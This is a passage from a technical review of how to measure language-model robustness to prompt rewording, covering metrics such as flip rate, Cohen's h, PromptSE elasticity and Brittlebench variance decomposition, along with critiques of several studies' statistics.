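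Some answers will be impossible to score, for example because the model ignored the requested format. Li and colleagues discarded such answers and dropped any item that didn't yield 100 valid ones in 500 attempts. That suits their study of how labels are distributed, but in a robustness test it could hide a failure that users would notice, such as a wording that makes the model ignore the format a third of the time. The tester should report unscorable answers as a separate count at each level of rewording.

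### Different scores for the same answers

In this invented example, a model answers each of five items once in the original wording and once in each of four variants at the same level of rewording. A 1 marks a correct answer.

| Item | Original | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

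The original accuracy is 0.60 and the average over the variants is 0.55. The usual scores come out as follows:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0.60 − 0.55 | 5 points |
| Relative drop, whole test | 1 − 0.55/0.60 | 8% |
| Relative drop, average over items | (0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4 | 19% |
| Flip rate | 5 of 20 comparisons | 25% |
| Drop to the worst variant | 0.60 − 0.40 | 20 points |
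| Items correct under every variant | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Elasticity | 1 − 0.25 | 0.75 |

The accuracy drop is small because the model's gains on item D offset most of its losses on B and C. The drop measures how many more failures to expect if everyone used the reworded prompts. The flip rate here counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so it better measures how much the wording matters for an individual user. A tester could instead count any change of answer, including a switch from one wrong option to another.

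### Relative drop and its alternatives

The relative performance drop for an item is

PDR = 1 − s_v / s₀

where s₀ is the score on the original and s_v is the average score on its variants. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this measure is lopsided. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so a few large improvements can dominate an average.

The measure is also undefined when s₀ is 0 and s_v is not. In one of their examples, Llama 2 wrongly answered yes when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It answered two of the five variants correctly, one in capitals and one that began with a capital letter and had no question mark. The relative drop cannot be calculated because the original score was 0. Studies that average over items usually leave such cases out.

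This omission can show a decline when overall accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model gets five of ten items right under the original wording. Under a variant, it gets two of those wrong but two others right, so its accuracy is still 50%. The two losses each count as a 100% drop, the two gains are undefined, and the other six items show no change. The average over the eight defined items is a 25% drop. Calculating one ratio from the overall accuracies avoids this problem, but doesn't show that the results for individual items changed.

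Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, as a replacement. Divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, it is

h = (2/π)(arcsin √s_v − arcsin √s₀)

A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 now scores −0.5, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The measure is also defined when the original prompt scores 0.

However, h scores equal changes in accuracy differently depending on where they occur. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 scores −0.295, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores only −0.141. The scores differ because proportions near 0 or 1 vary less by chance, so the same difference is easier to detect there. For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, both falls mean 20 more failures per hundred requests. The plain difference in accuracy is easier to interpret, and h is more useful for comparing how detectable the effects are.

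### Best and worst wordings

A worst-case score shows how badly an unlucky user might fare. It can be the lowest overall accuracy of any variant, which is 40% in the example, or the accuracy when each item is scored on its own worst variant. The second method gives 20%, because the model answers only item A correctly under all four variants. This method is the right one when each item has its own set of paraphrases, because V2 of one item is then unrelated to V2 of another.

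Someone building a product may care more about the best wording, since they can choose the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum over wordings for this purpose and the average for judging a model in general. For a platform with many uses, they combine the two:

Sat = 1 − (Max − Avg)

CPS = Sat × Max

Sat (saturation) is high when a model's average score across wordings is close to its best score. A model with a maximum score of 0.80 and an average of 0.60 has a saturation of 0.80 and a combined performance score of 0.64.

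The highest and lowest scores depend on how many wordings the tester tries. Suppose wording has no effect on a model, and each answer is right half the time by chance. On 100 items, the worst of five wordings would score about 44% on average, and the worst of 30 about 40%. The best of 240 wordings would score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues had roughly that many wordings for each of ten simple language tasks. They advise developers to check the best-scoring prompt on new items, which guards against this kind of luck.

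Romanou and colleagues also report the worst result in each group of changes, but their word-level group has six kinds of change and their paraphrase group has three, so the word-level group has more chances to produce a bad result. That probably isn't enough to explain the large difference they found for Claude Opus 4.5, but a fair comparison would give each group the same number of attempts.

### Separating wording from difficulty

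A model's results vary partly because some items are harder than others. Romanou and colleagues separate this from the effect of wording by splitting the variance of the correct and incorrect answers in two:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, D is the item, and P is the wording. The first term is the variance of the items' average scores. The second term is the average variance within items, where only the wording changes.

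For the four variants in the example, the items' average scores are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. An item with an average of p has an internal variance of p(1 − p), so the wording term is

(0 + 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.1375

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, of which 0.1375 is due to wording and 0.11 to item difficulty. Brittlebench's brittleness score is the share due to wording, 0.1375/0.2475, or 56%. For a model's overall score, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the wording variances across benchmarks by the sum of the total variances, so benchmarks with more variance count for more.

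This share depends on the items as well as the model. Suppose the wording term is 0.05. If the items are similar in difficulty and contribute another 0.05, the brittleness score is 50%. If the test also includes very easy and very hard items, so that difficulty contributes 0.15, the score falls to 25% even though the wording has the same effect. The wording term itself is therefore worth reporting next to the share. Twice that term is the chance that two wordings picked at random, with repeats allowed, give different results.

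Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar competence on these tests, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. But the high share may also reflect guessing, since a model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option each time the question is reworded. This is especially likely on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

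The appendix to *Brittlebench* gives a fuller version with a third term for R, the individual run:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

To see why the last term matters, suppose a model answers one wording of an item correctly 90% of the time and another wording 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so the total variance within the item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between the two wordings' true rates is only 0.04. The other 0.17 is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, and comes from randomness between runs. A tester who ran each wording only once would attribute all 0.21 to wording, more than five times the correct amount.

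A model that tossed a coin for every answer would get a brittleness score of about 93% on the 15 kinds of change in Brittlebench, even though wording had no effect on it. Real models at low temperatures are much less random, but two or three runs of each wording, even on a subset of items, would let the tester estimate the third term instead of assuming it is close to zero.

### PromptSE's score, step by step

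Ma and colleagues begin with a score for each prompt that gives more weight to the programs the model considers more probable. If the model writes m programs with probabilities π₁ to π_m, the weight of program j is its probability divided by the sum of them all, and the score is the total weight of the programs that pass the tests:

Acc_soft = Σ π̂_j × pass_j, where π̂_j = π_j / Σ π_k

Suppose four programs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the first and third pass, the score is 0.625, compared with a plain pass rate of 0.5.

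Weighting programs by probability is meant to distinguish confident solutions from lucky guesses. But sampling already produces probable programs more often, so the weighting counts probability twice. If a model writes a correct program 60% of the time and one particular wrong program 40% of the time, its pass rate is 0.6. With many samples, the weighted score approaches 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Unless the tester corrects for length, short programs will also dominate the score, because a program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.95 per token, a 50-token program is 13 times as probable as a 100-token one.

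The next step is elasticity. For a prompt p and a distance d with n variants,

Elasticity(p, d) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |Acc_soft(p) − Acc_soft(v)|

If the original scores 0.8 and its two variants score 1.0 and 0.6, both differences are 0.2 and the elasticity is 0.8.

Many commercial models don't provide output probabilities. For these, Ma and colleagues offer PromptSELight, which uses plain pass rates. It also changes the order of the calculation by averaging the variants before comparing them with the original. In the same example, 1.0 and 0.6 average to 0.8, which equals the original score. The elasticity is therefore 1, meaning perfect stability, even though the model's results changed by 20 points on both variants.

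PromptSELight averages first, which lets gains and losses cancel, so for the same pass rates its order of calculation never gives a lower elasticity than PromptSE's. The two orders give the same result when the original prompt scores 0 or 1, because the variants can then differ from it in only one direction. Across 14 models, the two methods' final scores had a correlation of 0.72. The methods also differ in whether they use probabilities, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the order. A tester without access to probabilities can avoid the cancellation by using plain pass rates and keeping PromptSE's order.

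### AUC-E and its missing third

After averaging elasticity over all the prompts at each distance, Ma and colleagues combine the three averages, E(0.1), E(0.2) and E(0.3), into AUC-E. They use Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve from evenly spaced points. For points 0.1 apart, the area is

(0.1/3) × (E(0.1) + 4E(0.2) + E(0.3))

Dividing this by the width of the interval, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, gives the average height of the curve:

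(1/6) × (E(0.1) + 4E(0.2) + E(0.3))

The paper's formula has 1/9 in place of 1/6, so AUC-E cannot reach the top of the 0 to 1 scale the paper describes. A perfectly stable model has an elasticity of 1 at all three distances, which makes the sum in brackets 6 and the highest possible AUC-E 6/9, or 2/3.

This limit is deduced from the printed formula. Ma and colleagues don't mention it, but their results match it. They report an elasticity of about 0.97 for the smallest models. Two-thirds of 0.97 is 0.647, and the AUC-E they give for Qwen-1.5B is 0.646. The error may have come from dividing the area by the largest distance, 0.3, instead of by 0.2, since dividing by 0.3 produces exactly 1/9.

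Every score is too low by the same factor, so the rankings are unaffected. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 corrects them, and the reported range of 0.404 to 0.646 becomes 0.61 to 0.97. Without this correction, even the most stable model appears far from perfect.

Simpson's rule also gives the middle distance four times the weight of each of the others. E(0.2) therefore has two-thirds of the weight in AUC-E, although Ma and colleagues list "equal weighting of perturbation distances" among the metric's design choices. Suppose one model has elasticities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and another has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.8, but their corrected AUC-E scores are 0.85 and 0.70. The rule assumes evenly spaced distances, and PromptSE's may not be. A plain average of the three elasticities would be simpler, and publishing all three would be better still.

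### Why weak models look stable

A model that always fails has perfect elasticity, because its score is 0 under every wording. Elasticity is also high for a model that nearly always fails. If it passes 3% of the originals and 3% of the variants, the average difference is at most 0.06, because the difference between two scores can't be larger than their sum. Its elasticity is therefore at least 0.94, no matter how it responds to wording. The same limit applies to a model that passes 97% of both. Elasticity can vary most for models with pass rates near 50%.

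This is a practical concern for PromptSE, whose 14 models had pass rates from about 3% to 82%. For models at the bottom of that range, a high AUC-E is weak evidence of robustness.

Ackerman and colleagues found the same effect on two tests. PopQA, which contains factual questions about people, books and other subjects, was hard for the seven models. They had much less difficulty with BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. "Change" here means the average absolute value of h.

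| Model | PopQA accuracy | PopQA change | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Granite-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Granite-Chat | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

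Rewording the prompts changed scores least for the least accurate models on PopQA, but for the most accurate models on BoolQ. Someone who saw only the PopQA results might conclude that better models are more brittle, and the BoolQ results alone might suggest the opposite. Much of both patterns could come from how close each model's score was to 0 or 1.

The simplest precaution is to report accuracy beside every stability score and compare models of similar accuracy. A tester can also compare models on items that each model solves some of the time, but should choose those items using a separate set of runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each item, and the tester keeps only those it solved on the first attempt. On a second attempt with the same wording, it will fail about half of them. If the tester uses the first attempt as the original score, accuracy will appear to drop by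 about 50 points.

### Estimating the noise floor

Elasticity falls short of 1 even when the wording has no effect, because two batches of answers to the same prompt rarely have the same pass rate. If the true pass rate is q and each batch has m independent runs, the average absolute difference between two batches is approximately

2 √(q(1 − q) / (πm))

where π is now the usual constant. With q = 0.5 and m = 16, the difference is about 0.14. Comparing a prompt with itself would therefore give an average elasticity of about 0.86. More variants or more items don't remove this error, because absolute differences are always positive and don't cancel. More runs do reduce it, but slowly, and halving it takes four times as many.

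Human answers also have a noise floor. Li and colleagues gave human annotators and five language models the same classification tasks under different instructions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the labels shifted. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. However, they had ten people per prompt and item, compared with 100 answers from each model, and they think the smaller samples probably inflated the human figure. That figure was also nearly the same for every change of instruction. A second group of ten people given the original instructions would have shown how large the divergence is when the instructions stay the same.

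As a control for any score, the tester can run the original prompt in several extra batches, each the same size as a batch for a variant. The scoring program then calculates elasticity, flip rate or the worst case as if those batches were variants. With five variants per level, the control needs five extra batches, so that the worst of five real variants is compared with the worst of five reruns.

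Comparing a score with 0 instead of with this floor can be misleading, because an average absolute change is above 0 if even one item changes. Ackerman and colleagues call such an average significant when its confidence interval excludes 0. Nearly any test would meet that standard, and 20 of their 21 results do.

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the observed difference, but this doesn't work for absolute differences. If the true pass rates for two wordings are 0.5 and 0.6, batches of 16 will differ by about 0.16 on average. Subtracting the floor of 0.14 leaves 0.02, although the real difference is 0.10. Squared differences don't have this problem. If a and b are the observed pass rates for the original and a variant, an unbiased estimate of the squared true difference is

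(a − b)² − a(1 − a)/(m − 1) − b(1 − b)/(m − 1)

The estimate for a single item can be negative, so the tester should average over all the items before taking the square root.

### Tests and intervals

Both wordings use the same items, so the tester should analyse the results in pairs. McNemar's test does this for one run of each wording. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right with the original wording and 150 with a variant. It gets 18 items right only with the original and 8 only with the variant. The test ignores the 174 items with the same result and calculates how often 26 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, which is about 7.6% of the time. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about 23%, because differences in difficulty between items would add noise.

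McNemar's test detects a net loss or gain. If 18 items changed in each direction, it would show no difference, despite a flip rate of 18%. To test for brittleness, the tester should compare that flip rate with the rate between two runs of the original prompts.

Answers to variants of the same item form a cluster. A model tends to fail all the variants of a hard item, so 30 variants of one item carry much less information than 30 separate items. If k answers from the same item have an average correlation of r, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be for independent answers. For 164 items with 30 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 15.5. The 4,920 results therefore carry about as much information as 317 independent ones, and an analysis that ignored the clusters would give confidence intervals about a quarter of the correct width.

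The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, handles this well if it resamples whole items. From 200 items, the program draws 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item includes its original, its variants at every level and all their runs. The program recalculates the score, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two levels, it should calculate the difference between their scores in each resample. Ackerman and colleagues resample this way, keeping each original with its variants.

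Romanou and colleagues resample their six benchmarks instead of individual items. The resulting interval shows how much the average might change with a different choice of benchmarks, but six is a small number to resample, and the interval doesn't isolate the uncertainty from items or reruns. In Mizrahi and colleagues' design, all the items in a task share the same instructions. Testers using such a design should resample both items and instructions, because a conclusion about rewording in general also depends on which instructions were tested.

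### Splitting the budget

More items, more variants and more runs all reduce error, but in different ways. Suppose each of N items has K variants at a level, the model answers each variant R times, and it answers the original R₀ times. The variance of the average accuracy drop at that level is roughly

(1/N) × (A + B/K + C/(KR) + C/R₀)

Here A is the variance in the true drop across items, B is the variance between wordings of the same item, and C is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. The following plans each use 12,000 runs for three levels with five variants per level. The calculations assume that A and B are each 0.02 and C is 0.12. The last column gives the average observed difference between a variant and its original when the model's true solve rate is 50% on both.

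| Items | Runs per variant | Runs of the original | Standard error of the drop | Difference from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 2.6 points | 0.14 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 | 1.4 points | 0.26 |
| 600 | 1 | 5 | 1.1 points | 0.50 |

The plan with 600 items gives the most precise estimate of the average accuracy drop. Extra runs per item can't make up for having few items, because N divides every term in the formula. The 600-item plan is nearly useless for measuring elasticity or finding which items are sensitive to wording, because chance alone makes a variant differ from its original by 0.50. The plan with 200 items is a sensible compromise for a test that reports both kinds of score, provided the tester estimates the noise floor with batches of three runs.

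The best split depends on A, B and C, which a pilot with about 30 items can estimate. If the model gives almost the same results on every run, C is small and one or two runs per variant are enough. If results differ a lot between variants of the same item, it is better to add variants. Some benchmarks also limit the number of items. HumanEval has 164 problems, so once a test includes them all, the rest of the budget has to go to variants and runs.

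## Whether results get worse as the wording moves further away

The evidence supports the idea that models do worse the further a prompt moves from its original wording for some kinds of change, such as adding more and more typos, but it is weak for rewording that keeps the meaning. Most studies compare different kinds of change instead of different amounts of the same kind, and those that do increase the amount rarely measure how much the finished text differs from the original.

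### An almost flat curve over three levels

PromptSE comes closest to a direct test. Across the 14 models that Ma and colleagues ran, the average absolute change in pass rate was 0.078 for light rewording, 0.082 for moderate and 0.078 for substantial. If the effect had grown in proportion to the nominal distance, the substantial figure would have been three times the light one.

However, an absolute change doesn't show whether results got worse. A problem whose pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.58 counts the same as one whose pass rate falls to 0.42. Like PromptSELight, this measure averages the variants first, so gains and losses on the same problem can cancel out.

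PromptSE's elasticity avoids this cancellation, and it also changed little with distance. CodeLlama-7B's elasticity fell by about 1.4% from the light level to the substantial one, and Qwen-14B's stayed between 0.61 and 0.62. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's varied more, between 0.58 and 0.66. Cancellation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the flat curve. The best evidence of a slope is that, for most models, the scores that weight programs by their probability declined mildly at larger distances.

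The flat curve is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same study. When Ma and colleagues analysed the effects of emotion, they found an average absolute change in pass rate of 0.242 for Qwen models, 0.207 for DeepSeek models and 0.197 for Llama models. Those families cover all 14 models, so the overall average can't be about 0.08 if both sets of figures describe the same quantity. A possible reason for the difference is that the emotion analysis averaged fewer variants at a time, so increases and decreases cancelled out less. If so, the changes underlying the flat curve are more than twice as large as those it shows.

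Ma and colleagues also concluded that performance and stability are "largely decoupled". The correlation between pass rate and AUC-E was −0.433 (p = 0.122), but with only 14 models the 95% interval runs from −0.875 to 0.249. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a strong tendency for better models to be less stable to a weak tendency for them to be more stable.

As further evidence that performance and stability are independent, they divided the models into four groups by high or low performance and high or low stability, which gave groups of 3, 4, 4 and 3. A correlation of −0.43 would produce groups of roughly 2.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so these counts don't show independence either. Some negative correlation is likely anyway, because models that fail nearly everything get high stability scores.

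### Agreement as paraphrases drift

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) used a finer scale and found a clearer decline. They studied prompts that ask a model to label texts for social science, for example by deciding whether a US senator's tweet is populist. A separate model, PEGASUS, paraphrased each instruction ten times at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5.0. GPT-3.5 then labelled up to 500 texts under every wording, while the line specifying the answer format stayed the same. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the labels agreed across wordings.

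Across 12 tasks, agreement generally fell as the paraphraser's temperature rose, but how quickly it fell varied widely. For several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump, agreement dropped below 0.8 or swung up and down at fairly low temperatures. It also fell quickly when the model guessed a person's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology. That task was the least stable even when the prompt didn't change.

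The decline doesn't show that accuracy falls with distance, because paraphrases generated at high temperatures can become incoherent or ask for something else, and different labels may then be correct. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat the low temperatures as the main test of equivalent wordings and the high ones as a stress test.

Their measure, alpha, compares the paraphrases with one another as well as with the original. A higher temperature makes the paraphrases more varied, so agreement could fall even if their average distance from the original stayed the same. Because alpha measures agreement rather than correctness, it would also fall if half of the wordings improved the labels.

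In the news tasks, a flaw in the original prompt may contribute to the instability. The instruction is to decide whether an article is "positive or negative", but the fixed line about the answer format also lists "neutral". A paraphrase that emphasizes the choice between two labels could make neutral labels less likely, even if it changes only a few words.

How fast agreement falls also depends on the model. On a task about party manifestos, agreement fell much faster as temperature rose for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4o. Barrie and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on four of the least stable tasks. It was more stable than GPT-3.5 on three of them, but about as unstable at guessing votes from the shorter profiles, where a better model can't recover the missing information.

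### Slopes that come from the scoring

Some of the decline in Barrie and colleagues' study came from badly formatted answers. As the paraphraser's temperature rose, GPT-3.5 more often returned answers that weren't among the permitted codes. When the researchers removed these answers, agreement improved sharply on two tasks that sorted voters' replies about the most important issue facing the country. Removing them made little difference to the vote-guessing task, so the instability there had another cause.

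This is a graded version of the problem that Hua and colleagues found with rigid scoring. Their 12 prompt templates changed both the instructions and the answer format, for instance by labelling options with numbers instead of letters, but they didn't compare degrees of rewording. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring. They report a range of 0.17 when a language model judged the answers, but this must be an error, because that range across 12 templates requires a standard deviation of at least 0.035 and they report 0.005. The intended figure was probably 0.017.

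Better scoring also made the models' rankings more consistent, though less so on harder questions. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. The paper's main table lists 0.90 for GPQA with the judge's scoring, but that figure includes three commercial models, and adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the rest makes a ranking look more stable.

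Human annotators found a similar difference. They reached the same verdict across all 12 templates on 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions but on only 52% of the sampled GPQA questions. Each sample had just 50 questions and one model's answers, but the contrast suggests that rigid scoring can't explain all the sensitivity on difficult tasks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and replacing it with a judge made little difference.

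If scores fall as the rewording gets stronger, a tester should therefore score the same responses twice, once with rigid scoring and once with a judge that accepts any correct phrasing. If a steep decline under rigid scoring disappears under the judge, stronger rewording has changed how the model presents its answers but not whether it gets them right. PromptSE is less exposed to this problem because it runs the code, although extra text around a correct program can still make it fail.

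### Word swaps and rearranged sentences

On the usual scale, replacing words is a light change and restructuring sentences is a moderate one. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that replacing words hurt performance more than restructuring sentences did. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in a passage; and AMEGA, which asks for free-form answers about clinical cases.

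For the lexical version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms throughout each item. For the syntactic version, a parser identified which grammatical changes a sentence allowed, such as switching from active to passive voice, and the same model made one of them. The table shows the average losses. Ranking agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the models keep the same order.

| Benchmark | Loss, synonyms | Loss, syntax | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, syntax |
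|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Changing the syntax had less consistent effects, and a few models scored slightly higher on AMEGA afterward. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar.

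The researchers didn't measure how far each version was from the original, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller distance did more harm. In their example from MMLU, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the lexical version, which uses synonyms, has a word-overlap distance of 0.38 from the original, and the syntactic version has 0.20. Counting word edits reverses the order, with 5 for the lexical version and 14 for the syntactic one. The lexical version is therefore lighter only if the tester counts edits or goes by the name of the level.

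A more serious problem with the same example is that the synonym version changes the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name for Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". The other options change too, with "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriter had instructions to preserve specialist terms, but Kostić and colleagues report no check of the finished variants. Someone who knows the theory could probably still guess the answer, but the question now also tests whether they can recognise a reworded term.

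If damaged terms caused much of the loss, synonyms should do less harm when the answer stays intact. The SQuAD results fit this prediction: the rewriter had to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered performance only slightly more than changes in syntax did. This isn't conclusive, because SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways. Repeating the MMLU experiment with the answer options unchanged would be a better test.

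Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss. But a model that already scores close to chance has few points to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from 86.1, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 from 58.0. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the larger model lost a smaller share of its margin above chance, 16% compared with 21%.

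### Changes that barely touch the wording

Changes that leave every word in place provide the clearest evidence against a general rule that results get worse as the wording moves further away. Romanou and colleagues compared prompt padding, which adds characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt, with paraphrases that changed the vocabulary, the syntax or anything the rewriter chose. The figures below are percentage points lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

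| Model | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.61 | 0.00 |

Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points, while even the worst paraphrase did not lower it on average. Paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score more than padding did. No single measure of distance from the original wording could predict both results, because whichever change counts as larger, the smaller one hurt one of these models more. These are worst cases from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap for the two smaller models is too large to dismiss as chance.

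Adding more changes of the same type seems to lower performance further. Romanou and colleagues report this effect after varying the intensity of typos, paraphrasing and padding. Their result is better evidence that performance falls as the wording moves further away than any comparison between types of change. How performance varies with the amount of change can still differ by type, as it did between synonyms and keyboard typos in the coding experiment by Paleyes and colleagues.

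Evidence from the newest models is even less informative about the effect of distance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied substantially, and the latest models generally showed only modest improvements. The main results use only the naturalistic rewording, so they can't show whether performance gets worse as the wording moves further from the original.

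The study's robustness score also makes that point hard to interpret. The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so it hides any improvement but still includes chance losses. If random variation gives the uncapped ratio a standard deviation of 0.10, a model unaffected by wording will average about 0.96.

Some rewordings may also make a task easier. One GAIA question asks for the population of a capital city that the agent must first identify, but a published variant of the question names the city. If stronger rewording gives away more of the answer, this can offset the harm done by unfamiliar wording.

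### What could make a curve flat

PromptSE's nearly equal figures might mean that how far a prompt moves from its original wording has little effect on models' results. Several faults in a test can also produce this pattern, and a tester can check for each.

#### Overlapping levels

Suppose a model loses 20 points for each unit of word-overlap distance. If the light, moderate and substantial variants have average distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it will lose 4, 8 and 12 points. If the rewriter follows its instructions only loosely and the averages are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, the losses will be 7, 8 and 9 points, and a small test could easily miss the difference.

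To check whether the levels overlap, the tester can plot each variant's loss against its measured distance, comparing only variants of the same problem so that differences in difficulty don't affect the result. If the loss grows with measured distance but not from one nominal level to the next, that suggests the levels overlap. Anyone with PromptSE's stored variants and scores could do this without rerunning a model.

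#### Noise in the original score

PromptSE compares all three levels with the same 16 programs generated from the original prompt, so chance error in that batch affects them equally. If a model solves a problem half the time, the batch's pass rate will be off by about 0.10 on average. The average for each level is much more precise because it covers 30 variants.

For such a problem, a model insensitive to wording would therefore show an average change of about 0.10 at every level. Noise would also make a real increase between levels look smaller. If the true change doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the measured change would rise only from about 0.11 to 0.13. The noise is smaller for problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so noise may account for only part of PromptSE's 0.08.

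Rerunning the original prompt as a control, scored in the same way as a level of variants, would show whether the curve is flat because it mostly reflects noise. If the reruns also change by about 0.08, it does. If the change is close to zero, rewording has a real effect, and the tester can ask why that effect doesn't grow.

#### Filtering

Ma and colleagues removed variants whose meaning had drifted, but they don't report how many they removed at each level, so the substantial level may be missing its most heavily reworded prompts. To find out, a tester can restore any discarded variants that kept the original meaning and score them. If accuracy at the substantial level then falls, the filter had masked a decline. If the restored variants do as well as the others, the filter doesn't explain why no decline appeared.

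#### Particular words

A model's results may depend on only one phrase in the prompt. The average loss at each level would then depend on the share of variants that change that phrase, which could be the same at every level. A test can check this by varying the phrase and the distance from the original wording separately, as in the following four wordings of the subsequence problem. The pass rates are invented.

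| Wording | Word-overlap distance | Names the problem | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function that gives the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in an array of integers. | 0.28 | Yes | 88% |
| Write a function that returns the length of the longest strictly increasing selection, in original order, from a list of integers. | 0.26 | No | 70% |
| I have some integers in a list. Find out how many elements their longest strictly increasing subsequence contains, and have your function hand that number back. | 0.67 | Yes | 86% |
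| Take a list of integers. You may drop any elements but must keep the rest in order. Write a function that returns the most elements you can keep so that each is larger than the one before. | 0.71 | No | 69% |

With these results, removing the name lowers the pass rate by 17 or 18 points, while more than doubling the distance lowers it by 1 or 2. If the pass rates were instead 88%, 87%, 71% and 69%, almost all of the drop would come from distance. A real test would need many problems and several wordings of each kind, because one awkward sentence could produce either pattern.

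#### An early loss

A model might also lose accuracy as soon as the wording departs from a familiar version, then lose little more as the rewording gets stronger. This is plausible for PromptSE because HumanEval has been public since 2021 and the models may have trained on its exact wording. Unlike noise, this effect should mostly lower scores, so it helps to record whether each score rose or fell as well as the size of the change.

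It also helps to add a level below "light", in which only one word is replaced, and to repeat the test on newly written problems. If a one-word change lowers scores on HumanEval almost as much as a complete rewrite does, but barely lowers them on the new problems, the most likely cause of the HumanEval drop is the model's familiarity with the original text.

#### Help from the rewriter

When a model writes the paraphrases, its style may also offset the harm from heavier rewording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for models because they standardise the language. To test this, people could write variants at the same measured distances from the original prompt as the machine-written ones. If accuracy falls with distance only for the human variants, the rewriting model's style is probably offsetting the harm.

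#### Real indifference to distance

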